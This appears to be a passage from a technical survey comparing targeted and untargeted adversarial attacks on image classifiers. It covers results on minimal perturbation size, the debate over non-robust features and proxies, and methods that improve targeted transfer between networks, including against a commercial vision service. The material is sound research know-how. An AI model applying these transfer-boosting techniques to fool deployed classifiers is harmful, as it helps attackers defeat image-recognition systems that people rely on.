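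They used three data sets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by 10 image generators, and the task is to identify the generator. For each data set and resolution, they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of the image model CLIP. They trained each kind in four ways (normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with an AI denoiser), which made 192 networks in all.

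The attack was a gradient search that took small steps, with no effective limit on the total change, and stopped at the first success. The researchers recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change to each number in the image) that was enough to succeed on 90% of the images. At each resolution, they compared targeted and untargeted tests on the network that best resisted untargeted attack. The errors below are in millionths, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The last column is the square root of the ratio of the errors, which gives the ratio of distances.

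| Data set and resolution | Network | Untargeted error | Average target | Hardest target | Average ÷ untargeted | As distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 64 | EfficientNet | 667 | 2,550 | 4,170 | 3.82 | 1.95 |
| VegSeed, 128 | ResNet-50 | 100 | 332 | 450 | 3.32 | 1.82 |
| VegSeed, 256 | ResNet-50 | 73.6 | 160 | 219 | 2.17 | 1.47 |
| VegSeed, 400 | ResNet-50 | 43.2 | 97.1 | 136 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
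| Food-30, 64 | ResNet-50 | 315 | 1,120 | 1,720 | 3.56 | 1.89 |
| Food-30, 128 | ResNet-50 | 149 | 472 | 746 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| Food-30, 256 | ResNet-50 | 86.5 | 253 | 359 | 2.92 | 1.71 |
| Food-30, 400 | ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 149 | 250 | 2.63 | 1.62 |
| ResynthDB, 64 | MobileNet | 71.1 | 246 | 459 | 3.46 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, 128 | MobileNet | 37.5 | 85.1 | 128 | 2.27 | 1.51 |
| ResynthDB, 256 | EfficientNet | 6.48 | 16.3 | 24.1 | 2.52 | 1.59 |
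| ResynthDB, 400 | CLIP | 3.28 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 3.90 | 1.97 |

In every row, a chosen label is on average 1.5 to 2 times as far away as the nearest label, and the hardest label is at most about 2.5 times as far.

The trend is less clear. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the gap tends to narrow as resolution rises. The ratio of errors fell from 3.82 to 2.25 on VegSeed but rose from 3.46 to 3.90 on ResynthDB, which they attribute to numerical fluctuations in very small changes. Another possible cause is that the type of network that was most robust on ResynthDB changed at 256 pixels and again at 400. The one at 400, CLIP with JPEG compression, shrinks every image to 224 pixels before classifying it, so the last row is a poor test of a larger input. On VegSeed, the steepest part of the fall, between 128 and 256 pixels, happened within one type of network. Food-30 is the cleanest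 comparison because adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every resolution, and the ratio fell steadily from 3.56 to 2.63.

The researchers also tuned the step size for untargeted attacks but fixed it at 0.01 for targeted ones. If the fixed step was too coarse for some networks, the targeted errors for those networks are too high, and so are the ratios.

They also report that the absolute gap in mean squared error shrinks on all three data sets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both errors shrink as images grow. Mean squared error divides by the number of values in the image, so a change of the same Euclidean length produces a smaller error in a larger image. Measured by Euclidean length, the gap on Food-30 grows from about 1.7 at 64 pixels to 3.2 at 400. Mean squared error is arguably the better guide to what a person would notice, but whether the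 absolute gap shrinks or grows depends on the measure.

### A theorem about large inputs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the relative gap to vanish. It relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in a space with many dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to any sufficiently large set. Their theorem has three premises:

1. Every input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, so the inputs fill a cube with n dimensions.
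2. Every label's decision region has at least some fixed share V₀ of the cube's volume, however large n becomes.
3. The images of each true class are spread out, so that their probability density never exceeds a finite limit U.

The argument starts with a region that fills at least half of the cube. The share of the cube further than ε from this region is at most e^(−πε²), whatever the number of dimensions. So at most 4.3% of the cube is further than 1 from the region, and at most 0.00035% is further than 2, although the cube's diagonal is 693 for an image of 400 by 400 pixels.

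A target's region usually fills less than half. The theorem deals with this by first widening the region by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀) / π).

The widened region must fill at least half the cube. Otherwise, the rest would fill more than half, with every point of the target region further than ε₀ from it, and the bound would imply that the target region has a volume below V₀. The earlier argument then applies with a total distance of ε + ε₀. The third premise converts volume into probability, so the chance that an image of a given class lies further than ε + ε₀ from the target region is at most U × e^(−πε²).

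Choosing the label therefore adds ε₀ to the length of the change. For 10 equal regions, V₀ is 0.1 and ε₀ is 0.86. For 1,000 equal regions, ε₀ is 1.48, so a hundred times as many labels less than doubles the added length. ε₀ doesn't depend on n, so if the mean squared error stays fixed as images grow, the total length of the change grows and ε₀ becomes negligible in comparison. Spread over 480,000 numbers, a length of 1.48 is a typical change of about half a brightness level out of 255.

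The Food-30 measurements don't match this. For 30 equal regions, ε₀ is 1.04 at every resolution, but the measured extra length was larger and roughly doubled across resolutions. This suggests that something else produces the falling ratio. It doesn't refute the theorem, which compares two guarantees rather than two actual distances.

The premises are also doubtful. The researchers defend the second by arguing that an accurate classifier must give each label a substantial part of the cube. But accuracy depends only on how the classifier treats realistic images, which fill a tiny part of the cube. Most of the rest is noise, and a classifier need not divide it evenly among the labels. Carlini and Wagner's digit network, for instance, labels an entirely black image 1 and an entirely white one 8. In the four-label example, D has no volume, so V₀ is zero and the theorem does not apply. If a label's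 volume shrank exponentially with n, as e^(−an) for some constant a, then ε₀² would equal an/π. The added length would grow as fast as the images did and never become negligible.

The third premise fails in the researchers' data. They fitted a box around the images of each class and measured its volume as e^(−λn), where a larger λ means a smaller box. On VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for images of 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 for 96 by 96. These values are rough because the researchers had to generate altered copies to get at least 30,000 images per class, but λ was well above zero for every class they tested. A class confined to a box this small must have a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere inside it, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the mean squared error exceeds λ/π.

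For λ = 0.80 that threshold is 0.25. Replacing an image with plain mid-grey produces an error of at most 0.25, so the guarantee applies only to changes large enough to destroy the image. The errors in the experiments were hundreds to tens of thousands of times smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accept that the theory is inconclusive for real images and leave open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks.

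### Which labels untargeted tests reach

An untargeted test that finds the nearest boundary also returns the wrong label on the other side, and a tester can count how often each wrong label appears. These counts can be very uneven.

The clearest evidence of such a skew comes from universal perturbations, single changes that fool a classifier when added to most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built them with an untargeted procedure. It goes through a set of images, uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would fool the network on each one, adds that change to the running total and shrinks the total to fit the budget. With a limit of 10 brightness levels per pixel, a change computed from 10,000 images altered GoogLeNet's label on 78.9% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

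They then drew an arrow from each label to the wrong label that most of its images received. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster pointed to a single label. These "dominant labels" resulted from the procedure, since nobody had chosen a target.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that dominant labels have large decision regions. They didn't measure the regions, and the skew could have another cause. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every image, so the images may all move towards the same label. In the four-label example, adding (0, 0.6) to any seed labelled A with x₂ above −0.1 produces the label C. This follows from the direction of the change and would be true even if C's region were a narrow strip just above the boundary.

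Similarity between labels also matters. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeated the analysis on VOC2012, a smaller collection of photographs, and counted how many images moved between each pair of labels. A few labels again dominated, but the strongest links were between labels in the same category, such as cat and dog. A tester who sees many images misclassified as "dog" would need to check their original labels before concluding that images of all kinds tend to be misclassified that way.

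A large number of untargeted errors may cover very few kinds of mistake. A universal perturbation is an extreme case because it applies the same change to every image. Searches that treat each image separately may spread their errors more evenly across labels. Recording the final label of every error takes no extra effort and shows how serious the problem is.

### Tables of sources and targets

Recording final labels still leaves out the labels that the untargeted search never reached. A source-by-target matrix includes them. It has a row for each correct label and a column for each target, and each cell holds the distance from seeds with the row's label to the column's label. For the four-label example, with one seed per row and the classifier right about all three seeds, the distances are:

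| Seed | To A | To B | To C | To D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), labelled A | – | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| (2, 0), labelled B | 1 | – | 0.73 | None |
| (0, 1), labelled C | 0.5 | 1.12 | – | None |

A perfect untargeted test returns only the smallest entry in each row: C at 0.5, C at 0.73 and A at 0.5. Neither B nor D appears, so we can't tell from the untargeted results whether a missing label is just further away or is never used by the classifier. The column for B shows that a change of about 1 is enough to reach B.

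The average of a column in the matrix shows how easily inputs from other classes can be changed to receive that label, and the average of all the cells gives the overall distance to a random target. Both averages can hide a single dangerous pair, such as malware that is easy to pass off as benign. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues computed full matrices for their three data sets but didn't print them. They report that every pair was attainable in practice and that higher resolution had the same effect on all of them.

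A matrix also needs many more seeds than a single average. Carlini and Wagner's grids of altered digits cover all 90 pairs but use one image per row. Turning a 7 into a 6 required one of the few visible changes, but this may be true of 7s in general or only of that image. VegSeed has 210 pairs and about 30 test images per class, so the error that suffices for 90% of the seeds in one cell depends on the three or four hardest images. A full matrix for ImageNet would have 999,000 cells.

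Empty cells need the most care, because a failed search doesn't prove that the target's region lies beyond the budget, let alone that it doesn't exist. With a budget of 0.7, searches from (0, 0) fail for both B and D, and the failures don't show that B is only 0.3 beyond the budget. Ruling out a label takes a proof that no allowed input receives it. This is easy for linear logits, but for neural networks, as Carlini and Wagner note, it is much harder than running an attack. Without such a proof, the accurate entry is "not found within 0.7", along with the search used. Leaving the cell out of an average would make the hardest targets look closer than they are.

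## What a targeted change shows about the features a classifier uses

A targeted test produces a changed input, which a tester can compare with the seed to see what changed. A table of distances records only how far the seed must move before it receives each wrong label. Suppose a search gets a picture of a dog labeled "plane" partly by making the picture bluer. The classifier then apparently treats blue as evidence for planes, which usually appear against the sky. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents this as a plausible case, not a measured one. Blue would be a proxy, a feature that the classifier treats as evidence for a label even though it does not define that label.

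The argument that targeted tests reveal proxies has four premises:

1. An untargeted test can succeed by removing evidence for the correct label or by drifting to any neighbouring label.
2. A targeted test must make the target outscore every rival.
3. The change therefore shows what the classifier counts in the target's favour.
4. If that content does not define the target, the classifier relies on a proxy.

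The second premise is true by definition if the test counts only inputs that receive the target label. But the label that an untargeted search ends at also scores higher than every other label. In the four-label example, the untargeted cross-entropy step to (0.39, 0.58) and the search aimed at C, which ends at (0, 0.7), both produce the label C. Both results are evidence about C, but the untargeted change also raises x₁, which helps only B. The label would still be C if x₁ were set back to 0, so a tester who treated the whole change as evidence for C would be partly wrong. The targeted change leaves x₁ at 0 and contains nothing irrelevant to C in this example.

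### Adding evidence and removing it

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) provide the best support for the first premise in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They distinguish masking, where the change is a faint negative of the object in the image and lowers the object's contrast, from generation, where the change adds features of another label. They found masking mostly in untargeted tests and generation mostly in targeted ones.

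The untargeted tests used 200 images from 20 ImageNet labels. For each image, they ran searches on 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the image, and averaged the resulting 2,700 changes. People who saw only the averaged change, rescaled to make it visible, picked the original image's label from the list of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the unaltered images correctly. Adding only the part of the change inside the object's outline lowered this to between 32% and 37%, depending on the search method, while adding only the background part lowered it to between 61% and 69%.

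The averaging probably makes masking look more dominant than it is. The changes from all 270 networks have to weaken the same object in the same place, but the untargeted searches can end at different wrong labels, so the features they add may partly cancel out. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes a similar asymmetry, in which changes from different networks weaken a car's shape and tyres in similar ways but can add a plane's features in many different ways. When Menn and colleagues used a change from a single network instead of an average, another network recognised the original object only about 5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

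*Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* also found masking in targeted changes, so a targeted search can succeed partly by suppressing the correct label. But lowering only that label's score can switch the classifier only to the runner-up. At the example's seed, lowering A's score alone by more than 1 always produces B rather than C. A target that starts far down the ranking must also overtake the wrong labels above it, so reaching it is better evidence of features that favour it.

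In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the two effects separately. They divided a successfully changed image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, undid the change in one square at a time, and recorded how much the correct label's logit recovered and how much the target's logit fell. If the target's fall was more than twice the correct label's recovery, they classed the change in that square as promotion. If it was less than half, they classed it as suppression, and anything in between as balanced. In an image of a badger misclassified as "computer", the changes in most squares promoted the target. In an image of a Japanese spaniel misclassified as "bullfrog", the changes over the dog's face mainly suppressed the correct label.

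However, this split depends on a property of the logits that doesn't affect the classifier's decisions. Subtracting 4x₂ from every logit in the four-label example leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but C's logit is now always 0 and A's is 2 − 4x₂. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) used to raise C's logit by 2. It now leaves C's logit unchanged and lowers the other three by 2, so the same move counts as pure suppression instead of pure promotion. The third premise therefore makes sense only if it means that the change shows what favours the target over its rivals.

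### Training a new classifier on the changed images

Even on that reading, a change might exploit a quirk of one network, a pattern that raises the target's score but is unrelated to real images of the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to check for this.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, coded y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, because it then helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. A useful but non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but small changes to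 the images can reverse its relationship to the label.

The experiment tests whether targeted changes contain such features:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. Choose a target for each training image and run 100 steps of gradient search to lower the target cross-entropy, within a small Euclidean budget (0.5 on CIFAR-10).
3. Relabel the changed image as the target.
4. Train a new network using only these relabelled images.
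5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their ordinary labels.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the first, they picked a label at random from all the labels, including the correct one, so the visible object doesn't help predict the new label. In the second, they always picked the next label on the list. For example, they changed every deer image towards "dog" and labelled it "dog", although people still see a deer. A network that learned from the visible objects would call deer "dogs" and fail the final test.

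| Images used for training | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed towards a random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed towards a fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on the ImageNet subset are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs. If the test images have the same proportions, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

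*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested another possible explanation for the random-target result. Suppose a clearly visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a search can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the images relabelled "cat" are half cats, now at 1.1, and half dogs, now at −0.9. Their average is 0.1, so the visible feature still points weakly to the right answer. With fixed targets, every image relabelled "cat" is a dog at −0.9, so the same feature points to the wrong answer.

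To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that small changes could not reverse. It scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. The matching CIFAR-10 result for the first figure is 63.3%, though Goh compares it with 88%, which is the ImageNet result. Such features therefore explain part of the random-target result, perhaps more than a linear classifier can detect. They don't explain the fixed-target result, which Goh accepts as plausible evidence for non-robust features.

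Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the new network had learned from the small changes or from the visible objects. They scored the network trained on fixed targets against the shifted labels, so that calling a deer a "dog" counted as correct. Its accuracy was 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the ordinary labels. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the changes instead, the new network's accuracy was 65.5% on the shifted labels and 5.8% on the ordinary ones. The small changes rarely altered the adversarially trained network's predictions, so they contained little information about the target, and the new network learned from the visible objects.

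The experiment supports the third premise for changes made by ordinary gradient search on standard networks. On average, such changes contain patterns that also occur in real images of the target class. However, the result comes from training on a large set of changed images, so it doesn't identify the patterns or show that any particular change contains one.

### Changes that match nothing in the data

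A successful targeted change need not contain any of these patterns. Nakkiran trained ten more CIFAR-10 networks and searched for changes that would make the original network return the target while the other ten still returned the correct label. The search minimised

target cross-entropy on the original network + average cross-entropy of the correct label on the other ten.

With changes limited to 8 brightness levels per pixel, the method fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary gradient search (99.6%). But only 0.8% of its changes produced the target class on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of the changes from gradient search.

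Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of change.

| Search and type of budget | New network's accuracy on ordinary labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, largest change per pixel | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's search, largest change per pixel | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary search, Euclidean length | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's search, Euclidean length | 2.8% | 70.8% |

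The networks trained on Nakkiran's changes learned almost nothing about the real labels. Both searches made the target class score higher than every other class, so a tester can't tell from reaching the target whether the change contains a feature of the data.

The results for ordinary search also show that the preference for non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues found, depends on the setting. With the per-pixel budget, the new network followed the visible object more often than the hidden change. Nakkiran used a smaller network, a different budget and 10 steps of search instead of 100, any of which may have contributed.

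In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they meant to claim only that some adversarial changes rely on useful features, not that all do, so removing a network's faults won't eliminate the problem. They add that Nakkiran's changes fail on new networks, and that new networks learn nothing from them, as their account predicts. This suggests testing a change on an independently trained network. If it works there too, it is more likely to contain a real feature.

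Overfitting can also let a small change alter a classifier's answer without corresponding to any real feature. Nakkiran made a data set of images that were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), a simple classifier can separate the two kinds even after every pixel is changed by 0.9. But a network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of just 0.01. Stopping the training early prevented this. A tester who concluded from these tiny changes that the network relied on a proxy feature would be mistaken, because they worked only as a result of how it was trained.

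Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions whether the experiment needs changed images. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and used it to label the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images that the first had mislabeled, leaving the images unaltered and keeping the wrong labels. The new network scored 49.7% on ordinary test images. Wallace concludes that the first network's mistakes pass on information about that network, and that Ilyas and colleagues' result is a special case of this.

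Engstrom and colleagues reply, in line with their own hypothesis, that the features pass from one network to the other. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label some green pictures of other things "frog", and the second network will learn the same association. This seems right, and Nakkiran's changes show that some sets of mistakes are uninformative. But Wallace's experiment weakens the case for targeted tests in particular, because nobody chose a target for those errors. Ordinary mistakes also contain evidence about the features behind each wrong label, and the results of untargeted searches might too. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare targeted changes with untargeted ones.

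### Why adversarial training makes the changes recognisable

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation implies that a targeted change can contain a useful feature and still look like noise. They analyse a simple case with two labels. Each number in the input has mean m for one label and −m for the other, with variance v for both. If the numbers vary independently, the best classifier gives each one a weight of m/v.

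Suppose the first number has m = 1 and v = 1, and the second has m = 0.1 and v = 0.0025. The sign of the first alone predicts the label 84% of the time, and the sign of the second alone predicts it 98% of the time. The second is the better feature, although it differs much less between the two labels. The weights are 1 and 40. From a typical input of (1, 0.1), the shortest change that reaches the boundary lowers the second number by 0.125 and the first by only 0.003. If the first number measured something people could see, such as an animal's shape, they would see no difference.

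Adversarial training has the same effect on the weights as replacing each variance with a larger one,

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ falls as the training budget grows. (Ilyas and colleagues derive this for a slightly simplified problem and small budgets.) With λ = 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85, and the shortest change lowers each number by about 0.55. The search now has to alter what people can see, because the training has made the classifier rely less on the feature that small changes can reverse.

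Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran targeted gradient searches on adversarially trained image classifiers, starting from ordinary images and aiming at several labels in turn. The resulting images resembled the target class, whereas imperceptible changes are enough to make a standard network predict the target label. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the same property of adversarially trained classifiers and notes that several later projects have used it to generate or refine images.

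Santurkar and colleagues also generated images from scratch. For each label, they started from a random blur with the average colours and layout of that label's images, then searched for an input that the classifier would give the label with high confidence. The ImageNet images scored 259 on a measure of how confidently another network classifies them, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The researchers caution that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which may inflate a score of this kind. BigGAN did better on a measure that compares generated images with real ones, scoring 7.4 against 36.0, where lower is better. The random samples printed in the paper are more convincing evidence that the objects are recognisable. For a tester, though, the searches that began with ordinary images of other labels are more informative, because the blurs already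 shared colours and layout with the target label's images.

The first premise looks weaker for adversarially trained classifiers. Santurkar and colleagues credit Tsipras and colleagues with finding that untargeted searches on these classifiers also add visible characteristics of the wrong label. A targeted search lets the tester choose which label to examine, but an untargeted search can also reveal features the classifier uses.

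### Deciding whether the content is a proxy

The fourth premise requires someone to look at the change and judge whether its content defines the target. Santurkar and colleagues could do this with classifiers they trained to distinguish horses from zebras, using targeted searches to turn one animal into the other. With a network trained against changes of limited Euclidean length, the searches altered relevant features such as stripes. With one trained against limited changes to every pixel, they had difficulty, which they attribute to the network's reliance on backgrounds instead of the animals. The background is clearly a proxy, but with only two labels, an untargeted search could have revealed it too.

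Adversarial training changes the features a network relies on, so using adversarially trained networks to find proxies in standard ones is also unreliable. A proxy found in the adversarially trained network may be absent from the original, and adversarial training may have removed a fragile proxy that the original uses.

The judgement is much harder for standard networks, because the changes that fool them are usually unrecognisable to people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and that explanations of a network that relies on non-robust features cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. A tester can reasonably call such a feature a proxy if it predicts the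 label in real images but people would not accept it as part of the label's meaning.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) show that a classifier can assign a target label to an image with very little recognisable content. Their search starts from a black image. It sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random level, keeps the change if the target label's probability rises, and repeats this up to 50,000 times. They ran it for all 1,000 ImageNet labels on three standard networks, including ViT-B/16, which uses the newer transformer design.

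| Network tested by Gupta and colleagues | Median probability of the target | Labels reached | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.61% | 100% | 3.62% |

For ResNet-50, 1.25% is about 630 scattered pixels. Gupta and colleagues then retrained the networks with such images under an extra label, but the search still reached median probabilities above 97% when they allowed it up to 150,000 attempts per target.

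These images satisfy the fourth premise as worded, because the dots favour the target but don't define it. Yet it would be odd to call a scatter of dots a proxy for a teapot. The black seed has no correct label and nothing limits how much the search can change it, so the result may be far from any photograph the classifier will receive. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a new network could learn the real labels from their images, but Gupta and colleagues did not run this test on theirs. The fourth premise therefore also needs to require that the content occurs in real inputs and affects how the classifier labels them.

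Untargeted tests can also help with that search, by examining the label that the classifier already gives an unaltered image. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, used the Boundary Attack to measure the untargeted distance for each image and compared it with the usual distance for predictions of similar confidence. An unusually short distance may mean that the prediction relies on non-robust features, so they gave those images to a person to check. They report finding more errors than the classifier's confidence would predict. They cite an earlier study that looked at the images needing the least change and found street lights against a blue sky labelled as traffic lights. The distance narrows down which images a person should inspect, but it doesn't identify the sky as the cause of the error.

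## Whether a test made on one classifier works on another

A change that also works on a second classifier is less likely to exploit a quirk of the first. The classifier that guided the search is the source, and the second one is the receiver. An untargeted change transfers if the receiver gives it any wrong label, and a targeted change transfers if the receiver gives it the target label. If G(x′) is the receiver's label for the changed input, y the correct label and t the target, the conditions are

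untargeted transfer: G(x′) ≠ y

targeted transfer: G(x′) = t.

The targeted condition is stricter, because two classifiers can agree on where errors begin without agreeing on the labels. Suppose the source is the four-label example and the receiver has the same logits, except that those of C and D are swapped. A's region is the same in both, so every error on the source is also an error on the receiver. But the receiver returns D wherever the source returns C, so a change that produces C on the source never produces C on the receiver. Untargeted transfer is therefore evidence that the boundary of the correct label's region is in similar places in both classifiers, while targeted transfer is evidence that both return the same wrong label beyond it.

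Whether a test works on another classifier also depends on how far the search goes past the source's boundary. If a receiver differs from the source only in that C's logit is 3x₂ instead of 4x₂, its boundary with C is at x₂ = 0.67. A search that stops at (0, 0.51) fails on this receiver, while one that continues to (0, 0.7) succeeds.

Published transfer rates aren't all calculated over the same set of attempts. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) counts only changes that already worked on the source classifier, which gives a higher rate than counting every attempt.

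### Early results from 2016

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) made the first large comparison of targeted and untargeted transfer in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly, and for each picked a target label far in meaning from the correct one. They then altered the images using one network as the source, with a typical change of about 23 brightness levels out of 255. Untargeted changes made the other networks misclassify 61% to 95% of the images. Targeted changes always made the source network return the target, but the other networks did so on at most 4% of the images.

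They then searched on four networks at once, using the average of the four networks' probabilities, and kept the fifth as the receiver.

| Receiver | Target label, one source | Target label, four sources | Any wrong label, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% |

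The targeted changes made on four networks were larger, at about 30 brightness levels, but enlarging the changes made on a single network hadn't helped, so most of the gain probably comes from using several networks. The changes may have transferred most easily to the ResNets because, when a ResNet was the network being tested, two of the four source networks were also ResNets.

Liu and colleagues also mapped the decision regions on a flat slice through the space of images around one photograph of an anemone fish. The boundary of the correct label's region was in similar places for all five networks. Just beyond it, in the direction of VGG-16's gradient, all three ResNets returned "orange", but further out the networks gave different labels. This pattern fits the transfer rates, although it comes from only one image.

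Average rates can also hide large differences between images. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated an expected transfer rate for each starting image. The mean for targeted changes was 0.02, and no image had a rate above 0.6. The paper concludes that it is hard to predict whether an individual change will transfer.

### Raising the target's score for longer

Better searches have considerably raised the transfer rates from a single source, so the earlier rates are now mainly of historical interest. One problem with the earlier searches was the vanishing gradient of the target cross-entropy. This loss changes by p(t) − 1 per unit increase in the target's logit. If the target has a single rival, that rate is −0.0025 when the target's logit leads by 6 and −0.00005 when it leads by 10. The source already assigns the target label by then, but a receiver with a more distant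 boundary may need a larger lead.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, used the logit loss, −z(t), instead. It falls by 1 for each unit increase in the target's logit, however confident the source is. No value of this loss guarantees success, because all the logits can rise together, but in a transfer test, success depends on the receiver's label anyway.

The tests compared the logit loss with cross-entropy on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. Each step randomly resized and padded the image so that the change would depend less on details of the source classifier. Earlier studies had usually stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted transfer to level off. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the targeted transfer rate after 20 steps was 26.9% with cross-entropy and 29.3% with the logit loss. After 300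 steps the rates were 42.6% and 72.5%, so a short test would have missed most of the difference.

The choice of target mattered too. Cross-entropy did better than the logit loss when the target was the runner-up label (89.9% against 83.8%), but worse when the target was the least likely of the 1,000 labels (25.1% against 52.8%).

Zhao and colleagues also sent 100 images to Google's commercial image recognition service, after searching on four networks at once. The two losses did equally well on untargeted errors, with the correct label missing from the service's list for 51% of the images made with each. They differed on targeted errors, since the target label appeared in the list for 18% of the images made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with cross-entropy.

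### Measuring the target's lead

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) used ResNet-50 to change 50 images and tracked the average gap between the target class's logit and the 20 highest logits among the other classes. With cross-entropy loss, the gap grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off (at 10, for example), after which all these logits fell together. With the logit loss, the gap kept growing, although the other classes' logits also rose.

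Their simplest remedy divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before computing the cross-entropy. A search that used to stall at a lead of v should now stall at about T × v. The table gives their targeted transfer rates after 300 steps.

| Source and receiver | Cross-entropy | T = 5 | T = 10 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 71.8% |
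| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 29.1% | 66.1% | 66.4% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 4.6% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.3% | 7.8% | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 3.0% |

A very high temperature T makes all the probabilities nearly equal, and the gradient then points in almost the same direction as that of the logit loss. When tests made on ResNet-50 were tried on DenseNet-121, T = 100 gave a success rate of 72.3%, close to that of the logit loss. Lowering T to 0.5 cut the rate to 19.5%.

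The shrinking gradient probably explains only part of this, because these searches ignore the gradient's length. Temperature also changes the gradient's direction. At T = 1 the search mostly raises the target's score relative to its few strongest rivals, while at higher temperatures it raises the score more evenly relative to all the other labels. The strongest rivals on the source may not be the strongest on the receiver.

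Transfer can also be improved without changing the loss. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) kept cross-entropy and added a fine-tuning stage, which raised the share of tests made on DenseNet-121 that worked on VGG-16 from 11.3% to 50.3%.

### Generators and features of the target class

Several recent methods train a generator, a network that takes an image and a target label and produces the change directly. *Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts a pretrained diffusion model, which generates pictures from noise. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to turn the target's name into a rough internal picture, which guides its generator, TGAF. The table compares these methods with the logit loss and with *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which optimises each image separately. The rates are for targeted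 transfer with a budget of 16 brightness levels, averaged over eight targets.

| Source and receiver | Logit loss | Everywhere | Dual-Flow | TGAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-152 | 1.7% | 34.4% | 77.1% | 61.9% |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 3.0% | 42.3% | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Inception-v3 to ViT-B | 0.6% | 5.7% | – | 33.0% |
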